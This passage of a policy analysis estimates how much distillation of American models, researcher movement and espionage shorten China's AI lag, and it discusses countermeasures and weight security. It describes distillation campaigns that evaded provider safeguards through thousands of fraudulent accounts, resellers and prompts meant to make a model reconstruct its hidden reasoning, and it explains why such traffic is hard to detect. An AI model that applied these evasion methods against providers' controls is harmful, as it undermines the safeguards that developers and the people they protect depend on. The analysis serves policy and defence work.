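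Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights. The model still became much better at hacking than K3, presumably because a model that programs well can also attack programs. Among the independent results that Franzen lists, K3 scored 58% on a version of the CyberGym hacking test and K3.1 Pro scored 95%. Someone with suitable data could also undo part of the filtering by fine-tuning.

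Filtering may work better in biology, where programming skill is less of a substitute for specialised knowledge. It also matters more there, because faster software updates don't protect people from a toxin. The last good opportunity to limit such dangers is before the weights are published, and Washington has no authority over the companies in Beijing and Hangzhou that decide whether to take it.

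## Estimating what distillation adds

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights private, a competitor can train its own model on the answers the developer sells. For much of 2026, American officials and companies accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Chinese companies' own papers leave little doubt that some of it happens, but it is far less clear how much it shortens the American lead.

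### From a prompt to a trained student

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. Distilling a model that is on sale usually takes four steps:

1. The developer writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in a program.
2. It sends them to the teacher and keeps the answers, along with the teacher's working if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers by checking the mathematics, running the code or having another model score the text.
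4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers one fragment at a time, much as in pretraining.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

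The student learns more from each answer if it can see the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives the next word a 60% chance of being "so", 30% "thus" and 10% "hence". A student that can see these numbers trains on all of them at once by minimising

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and qᵢ is the student's. This was the original meaning of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which adds that closed models don't give customers the information it requires. A customer sees only the word the teacher picked. If that was "so", the student's loss is −log q for "so" alone. Over many samples the average comes to the same thing, so text teaches the same lesson with more noise and takes more examples. Anyone who downloads open weights can use the full probabilities.

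A strong model can also help a developer that never copies its answers. It can score the student model's own attempts, and reinforcement learning then uses those scores as rewards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude this way. A strong model can also speed up the work of the people building the student. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, alleges that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and check its internal software.

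### Which abilities transfer

DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on R1's answers and published them. Their results show how performance changes as the student model gets smaller. Epoch AI compares their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Weights active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
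| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability on MATH, but it scored well under half of what R1 did on AIME. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude, but reduced the compute needed for a given GPQA score only severalfold. Distillation can therefore save far more compute for a developer that wants one narrow skill than for one that wants a good general model.

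Distillation transfers knowledge less well than method, since a student model can't learn facts that never come up in the examples. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests of recall. They come closer to the larger models in ordinary use. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

The ability to do long agentic tasks is even harder to copy. Interconnects explains that reinforcement learning requires the student to learn from its own attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the compute. A teacher's answers can give the student a good starting point but can't replace this practice. Even simple copying sometimes fails, because some teachers' answers unexpectedly make the student worse.

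Anthropic argues that safeguards are unlikely to survive distillation. This is plausible because a developer collecting answers about programming has no reason to collect refusals. But whether a model helps with dangerous requests also depends on its developer's own safety training, so weak safeguards in Chinese models are poor evidence of distillation.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also accused Alibaba of extraction in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, according to The Standard.

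| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic programming, tool use |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, programming, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |

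*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology and security think tank SCSP, gives a total of at least 44.8 million. The four figures add up to 45.35 million. SCSP probably got the lower total by adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to the rounded "over 16 million" that Anthropic gave for the other three.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, and the company competes with all four firms and lobbies for tighter controls on them. But it has evidence that outsiders lack. It says it linked the accounts to the firms through network addresses and account data, and that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The totals could be too low, because they leave out whatever Anthropic missed. They could also overstate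 the training data, because some exchanges might have been failed experiments or ordinary office work.

OpenAI made a similar complaint in February. According to Just Security, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs.

On 23 April, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published a memorandum accusing entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, as quoted by PC Gamer. He wrote that the resulting products only appear comparable to the originals on selected benchmarks, in a passage quoted by Lebovic (2026) in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. The State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In July, after the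 launch of Kimi K3, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable.

The three security agencies made the strongest claims. On 8 September they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models, and they called distillation the "core" of these companies' AI development. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it.

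Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to treat the lists as a precise record of what went into each model.

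None of the six companies answered questions from The Next Web or the other reporters it cites, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter. China's embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander". After the Kimi K3 accusation, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

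The blanket denial is not credible. Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Chinese regulators were less categorical in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

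### Turning a saving in compute into months

By the lag formula, a q-fold saving in effective compute brings a follower ln q / ln g years closer to the frontier.

| Saving in effective compute (q) | Months saved if g = 15 | Months saved if g = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 4.2 |

Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold saving therefore implies between two and seven months. The evidence for that guess is thin. One example is Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used.

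The calculation also leaves out what a Chinese company would do if it lost access to Claude. The company could pay people to write examples, use its own best model as the teacher or download somebody else's, so its lag would probably grow by less than the table shows.

### A main support or a minor one

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Interconnects did not consider distillation crucial to Chinese post-training and had expected the subject to fade as reinforcement learning became more important.

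Interconnects calculates that if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

DeepSeek is evidence against the view that distillation explains most of China's progress. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude, which Interconnects thought would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4. Yet V4 was three to six months behind the frontier by the company's own estimate, quoted in Lawfare, and eight months behind by CAISI's. However, the security agencies say that DeepSeek also used GPT, Gemini and Grok, so it may have distilled more than Anthropic's count shows.

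Chinese developers have also made advances that copying can't easily explain. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and counts Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as homegrown. Fedasiuk wants to punish the fraud, but expects stopping distillation to slow Chinese progress without ending it.

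The timing is another reason for doubt. On SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the two countries fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The security agencies date DeepSeek's campaign from late 2024, Moonshot's from mid-2025 and most of the others from late 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before most of the alleged campaigns, and the gap widened as they began. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but SCSP itself accepts that convergence on benchmarks can't show how much came from copying. Developers who read the same papers, buy from the same data suppliers and aim at the same tests tend to converge anyway.

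Uneven scores are more specific evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because it was trained on Claude's filtered answers, but a lack of practice could also explain the weakness, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did far better after more reinforcement learning. Lebovic offers another counterexample, Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which was supposedly distilled but was not strictly worse at hacking than the American models.

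### What happened when access tightened

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic got better at blocking distillation, which gave the best test so far of how much Chinese developers depend on it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards. Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards and any other problems had together delayed it by perhaps a month or two.

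The same person said that new American restrictions on renting chips abroad could delay the model into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's much-quoted warning that the time between its major releases could double to a year is also about overseas computing power rather than distillation. Ahmed attributes a gap that might reach nine months to both crackdowns and China's still-maturing chips, so his figure doesn't measure the effect of distillation alone.

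Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion weights and said that a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Reuters. Moonshot probably would not have switched if distillation no longer helped, but its ability to switch also means that losing access to any one company's models does limited damage.

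Distillation seems most likely to shorten the Chinese lag by two to four months. This estimate is in the lower part of the formula's range, to allow for the substitutes that a company blocked from distilling would find. It could easily be wrong by a couple of months either way. If it is about right, the lag of six to eight months that CAISI measured would have been roughly eight to twelve months without distillation.

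Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further, suggesting that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending both distillation and China's access to restricted chips. At g = 15, a 12-month lead requires a 15-fold advantage in effective compute, and a 24-month lead requires 225-fold. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute, which gives a lead of 10 to 11 months. A delay in the spread of ideas could raise that to a year. A 24-month lead would require a much larger compute advantage than Anthropic describes, as would a 12-month lead if the frontier is growing 100-fold a year.

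### Why a model on sale can always be sampled

A student model trains on the same text that customers pay for. The provider can choose its customers, limit how much they buy and refuse some requests, but it can't control what they do with an answer once they have it. Fedasiuk concludes that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because even a legitimate customer can turn the answers it buys into training data.

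Providers can rarely tell from a single request that someone is using it for distillation. Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which thousands of honest customers might also want. It becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Providers may therefore be able to stop people from collecting answers on a large scale, but a project like the one in Shanghai, with 5,000 answers, would look like normal use. Small collections can still teach another model a narrow skill.

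### Countermeasures and what they cost

Detection systems look for coordinated accounts, repetitive requests and unusually heavy use. The alleged Alibaba campaign shows why distillation is hard to detect. Its 28.8 million exchanges were spread over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, or about 26 per account per day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. Distillers also hide their identities by using resellers and false accounts, and they replace the accounts that providers close.

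Even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers, because they vastly outnumber distillers. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of other accounts. About nine in ten flagged accounts would then be innocent. These mistakes matter more because the security agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing it. An open refusal would be much safer for anyone using a model in medicine or engineering.

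Hiding a model's reasoning removes some of the most useful training material but still gives customers the final answer. According to Interconnects, fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning. Hiding it also makes it harder for users to check how the model reached its answer and gives outside researchers less to study. The protection is incomplete, because Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning.

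Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories it says distillers exploited most often. Customers in these categories are also the least able to put up with delays and paperwork.

A company can go further and release a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. This probably protects a model better than any filter, though not as well as keeping it wholly internal. But the company gives up most of the revenue that would pay for the next model, and according to Interconnects, no leading company is likely to risk withdrawing general access for developers.

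Sharing information helps because a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each of them. Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other labs and cloud companies, and the White House has offered to help coordinate. But sharing also lets more companies learn about one another's customers, and a customer wrongly flagged by one provider could lose access to all of them. The benefit depends on everyone taking part, as Moonshot's move to Google and Meta shows.

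So far, the law does little to prevent distillation, which is not illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, but those are hard to enforce against a company in China. As of June, American export controls did not cover it either (Osmonbekov, 2026). Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that extraction through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and a House committee has unanimously approved a bill on the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July.

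A law against distillation in general would do more harm than good. American companies distil their own models and Chinese open ones, and academics and small developers rely on the technique because they can't afford the compute to work without it. Fedasiuk's proposal to sanction industrial-scale fraud is better targeted, since it would penalise companies for how they got access and leave ordinary research alone. Sanctioned companies could also lose foreign customers and suppliers, which would hurt Alibaba much more than a closed account does. The government would have to prove which company was behind the accounts, and the mismatched dates in the agencies' September advisory suggest that it would need to prepare its evidence more carefully.

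## Estimating what people and spies carry away

Even if a company blocks a distiller's accounts, its employees may leave with knowledge that no model's answers reveal, such as which methods the company tried and dropped. Most researchers who take such knowledge abroad do so lawfully, when they change jobs or go home after a degree. A few people steal documents, and a foreign intelligence service could steal the model weights.

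### Where Chinese researchers train and work

The most detailed evidence on the lawful movement of people is about DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. According to the Hoover Institution, which published the study, they could identify the background of 201 researchers with confidence. Of these, 171 were affiliated with Chinese institutions and 15 with American ones. Only 24% of the contributors had ever had ties to the United States, and 63% of that group had spent just one year there, so fewer than one in ten of all contributors had spent longer.

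The few researchers with American experience matter more than their number suggests. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, a later update, Johnston and Zegart count 80 researchers with an American affiliation and describe them as the most accomplished group in the pool. Most of them now work in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of those went back too. Length of stay did not predict who returned, though thirteen people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

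These figures don't measure the rate at which Chinese researchers leave America, because they cover only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. That excludes nearly everyone who went to work for Google or OpenAI and stayed. The figures also don't show how many people DeepSeek hired from frontier developers, since an American affiliation can mean a year as a student. But they make it unlikely that DeepSeek owes most of its skill to people who trained in America.

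Other Chinese companies have hired senior people directly. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, and in December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. The Chinese government also worries about leaks in the other direction. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would reveal confidential information.

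### What a recruit knows

Departing researchers cannot legally take documents or disclose trade secrets, even from memory, but they can use their general skill and experience in a new job. California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The line between skill and secrets is hard to enforce. For example, courts can treat detailed knowledge of failed experiments as a trade secret, but a recruit can advise against a proposed experiment without explaining why.

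Such advice can save months, because most research compute goes into finding out what works. Suppose a developer has 20 plausible ways to fix a problem in training, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. Trying them in random order takes (20 + 1) / 2 = 10.5 tests on average, or 21 weeks. A recruit with good judgement might rule out 15 of the failures at the start. Testing the remaining five takes (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 tests on average, or six weeks, so the recruit saves about three and a half months. A company with enough chips to run all the tests at once would save compute instead of time.

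Specific knowledge loses its value quickly. If Chinese developers learn a typical insight six months late anyway, what a recruit knows on leaving will be common knowledge in China six months later. Judgement about which experiments are worth running stays valuable for longer.

If recruits brought half of the leader's insights to China three months early, the average delay would fall by six weeks. With algorithms improving tenfold a year and training compute growing fivefold, this would shorten China's overall lag by roughly a little less than a month. Nobody has measured how many insights recruits bring or how early, so this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Shortening the lag by half a year would take a much larger flow of senior people.

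### What the United States gains from foreign researchers

American developers recruit much of their staff through the same freedom of movement. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% had earned theirs in the United States.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousandfold increase in top researchers speeds up progress 25-fold, which implies that speed grows with the number of researchers to the power of about 0.47. If that relation also holds for smaller changes, losing 38% of its top researchers would slow America's algorithmic progress by roughly a fifth (0.62^0.47 = 0.80). America would lose about 2.4 months of algorithmic progress every year, and some of those researchers would go to work for its competitors. No government is likely to expel every Chinese researcher,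 but doing so would set America back more than recruitment by competitors does. By the estimate above, recruits shorten the lag by about a month, and that month does not grow from year to year.

Restricting student visas seems likely to do more harm than good, for similar reasons. A Hoover Institution summary warns that it could help China develop talent faster while reducing American influence. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) urges Washington to compete for the best researchers instead. Most of DeepSeek's researchers became capable without going to America, which supports both arguments. First-year students also don't know any company's secrets. A government that wants to limit what people carry away would do better to control who sees the most valuable methods than who enters the country.

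### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A spy can take exact copies of things that a recruit could only remember. The value of a theft depends on whether the spy gets model weights or methods.

Stolen weights, like published ones, give the follower a finished model at once. A government with a modest number of chips could use the stolen model for hacking or military research even if it lacked the capacity to serve it to the public. The model gets no better after the theft unless the thief trains it further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The thief could also distil the stolen model using its full probabilities, which paying customers never see.

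Stolen methods, like the bomb designs that Soviet spies took from the United States, are useless until somebody applies them. To do that, the follower needs skilled people and must train a new model, but it can reuse the methods in every later model. Methods are also harder to guard than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can keep weights on a few secure servers, whereas insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on an important insight in a short conversation. A thief who gets the weights can also learn some of the methods used to make them.

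### A theft on the day training ends

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, because it has a 3.3-fold deficit in chips and a threefold deficit in methods that the leader has kept secret. At g = 15, it is 10.2 months behind. A spy then steals from the leader on the day the leader finishes training a new model. We assume that the frontier advances smoothly, that nothing else changes the two deficits, and that the follower needs three months to train a model with stolen methods.

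| Months since the theft | Lag if the spy took weights | Lag if the spy took methods | Lag if the spy took both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

If the follower steals only the weights, its lag falls to zero and then grows by a month every month. After 10.2 months the follower's own models reach the level of the stolen one, and the theft no longer helps it. In reality the frontier advances in steps, so the lag would stay at zero until the leader's next model appeared. If that took five months, the follower would fall five months behind on the day the model appeared.

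Getting the leader's methods cuts the follower's lag by 4.9 months for as long as the leader would otherwise have kept them secret. The remaining 5.3 months come from the follower's shortage of chips. It can reduce that shortage only by making, buying, renting or smuggling more.

This example assumes that a stolen model doesn't help the follower do research. If the model can do much of the work of an AI researcher, the follower can use it to find better methods, and a theft of weights starts to have the lasting effect of a theft of methods. The follower has fewer chips, so it still couldn't run as many copies as the leader. Even so, protecting weights matters more as models get better at AI research.

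### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, 2024) proposed a five-level scale for the security of weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five matching levels for insights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What protecting insights involves |
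|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security hygiene |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Established company practice, such as giving access only to people who need it |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Formal classification, insider-threat programmes, separate networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, limits on travel and remote work |
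| 5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | Stricter versions of the level 4 measures, perhaps with government help |

A company does not need the same security level for everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights because it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

Developers don't publicly rate themselves on RAND's scale, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Some use their own standards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened its protection of the weights against sophisticated non-state attackers, but its policy did not aim to stop a state that singled out the company. This level of protection corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3. To protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier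 developers may already take the measures in levels 1 and 2 and could begin on level 3 today, which suggests that many have not finished it.

Probably nobody has reached level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of the requirements for it. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by the Substack writer multipliercg, describes a task force that has been building prototypes so that companies can eventually adopt the standard. Until they do, a leading developer should assume that a state could steal its weights if the state made the theft a top priority.

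### The public cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began taking confidential files in May 2022 and eventually had thousands of pages. The government said 105 of the documents were trade secrets about how Google designs chips and combines them into supercomputers for training AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China and told investors it could replicate this technology.

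In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

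In October, the US government also sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese investor in start-ups, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions that reach investors may deter more people than a short prison sentence does, because they make it harder to raise money for a business built on stolen files.

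There is no public evidence that Ding's files helped a Chinese developer train a better model. The files were about building computing systems, and plans for a chip are useful only to someone who can get it made. The judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The OpenAI case is still open. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted audio recorder in an executive conference room, about two days after someone installed it. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company regularly used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and its dealings with governments. On 9 October, federal authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly planting the recorder. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed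 its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

The engineer faces a single charge of intercepting conversations and pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Judge Alex Tse granted bail later that month and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence says prosecutors have conceded that they found no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors object that the defence is treating their investigation as finished. The trial should begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). Nobody has publicly connected the case with China, so it is not evidence about how China's lag has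 changed.

### Thefts that nobody has discovered

Neither case involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public hears only about thefts that someone detects and decides to disclose. Suppose there was an even chance that a state stole such weights in the past year, and that one such theft in five would have become public by now. The fact that no theft has become public lowers the chance only from 50% to 44%:

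(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44.

We also learn little from the known cases about professional spies, who are harder to catch than employees acting alone. Even Ding, whom the judge thought disorganised, began taking files almost two years before his arrest in March 2024.

Stolen weights have probably not gone into China's leading commercial models. A Chinese company that sold a recently stolen frontier model would have a product about as good as the American ones, but CAISI and AISI found that the Chinese models they tested were months behind. This evidence is indirect, and the tests can't show whether a government is secretly using stolen weights or how much of a Chinese model's performance comes from stolen methods.

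### What strict security costs

Protecting insights from a capable state would change researchers' daily work. At levels 4 and 5, a company would have to divide its research into compartments, vet its staff intensively and restrict their travel and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because insights are part of so much ordinary work. Compartments also make teams likely to repeat each other's failed experiments, as secretive companies do.

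Strict security stops extending the lead once the progress the leader loses exceeds the delay imposed on followers. Suppose it delays the spread of insights by another six months but slows the leader's own algorithmic progress by 10%. The leader then loses 1.2 months of that progress a year, and the benefit is gone after five years. If research slows by 30%, it is gone after 20 months. A follower that borrows from the leader would slow down too, so the real break-even point is somewhat later. Nobody has measured how much strict security slows AI research, so it is unclear whether it would lengthen the lead or shorten it.

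Recruitment could also suffer. Researchers with a choice of employers may prefer one that allows remote work and foreign travel, and vetting to government standards could exclude many people born abroad. Because the three leading American companies are so closely matched, one that adopted level 4 alone might lose staff and fall behind the other two. A government could avoid this by imposing the same rules on all three, though they would still compete for staff with employers abroad.

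Weights are easier to protect, because a company can isolate the servers that hold them without restricting what every researcher says. It therefore seems sensible to secure weights to a high level first and reserve the strictest rules on people for the few insights that would help a rival most. Levels 4 and 5 may take years to prepare, since they need new buildings, supplier checks and vetted staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might eventually need this protection to start planning now. A company that waits until its models can do most of its research will have to rely on the protection it already has.

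## Comparing with earlier technological leads

Rivals have used spying and copying to try to close national technology leads before. Some of those leads lasted three or four years, while others have lasted more than a decade. The dates below are first tests for the bombs and entry into service for the ships and aircraft.

| Technology | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany | 3 to 5 years |
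| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| F-22-class stealth fighter | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | 12 years, for a weaker aircraft |

All these gaps are much longer than America's lead in AI, but the technologies also changed more slowly. The F-22 took about 20 years to develop, so a 12-year gap was little more than half a development cycle. American companies release stronger AI models every few months, so a six-month lag can equal one or two generations.

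### The atomic bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union had known much earlier that a bomb was feasible. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says that a secret British report on building one reached Moscow in October 1941. The German army was approaching the city, the head of the secret police suspected a trick, and nobody acted on the report. Stalin approved a small project in 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

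The best-known spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, sent detailed information from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, then chose to follow the American route, according to The New York Review of Books. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies. He believes stolen secrets saved it months or even years, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years, which would mean the American monopoly would have lasted about six years without spying, instead of four.

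Two years may be too high, because physics was not the main obstacle. Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium. Without enough uranium, stealing a design two years early would not bring the first test forward by two years. Soviet scientists found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov said it saved a year on their first reactor. But the intelligence also helped them decide which plants to build, so it probably saved some time on the industrial work.

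Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, slowed the Soviet bomb project by controlling uranium, but he couldn't stop it because he controlled only the known deposits. Once Soviet prospectors searched in earnest, they found large ones in East Germany. Advanced chips are harder to replace than uranium because a country has to learn to manufacture them.

Gordin also finds that the Americans with the most secret information tended to make the worst forecasts. In late 1945 Groves told the Senate that a secret Soviet project would probably take 15 to 20 years. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years. Groves was right about the obstacles but did not expect Stalin to sacrifice so much of the civilian economy to overcome them. Someone who knows how hard it was to build a frontier AI model could make the same mistake about China.

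The American lead in the hydrogen bomb was even shorter, and Fuchs's spying apparently did little to shorten it. The Soviet Union tested a less advanced design in August 1953 and a true two-stage bomb in 1955. According to The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990), experts concluded that Fuchs had passed on almost nothing useful about the hydrogen bomb, and that Soviet scientists may instead have worked out the crucial idea from the fallout of American tests. When OpenAI launched a reasoning model, it similarly revealed that the approach worked.

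### Why Germany caught up quickly and China did not

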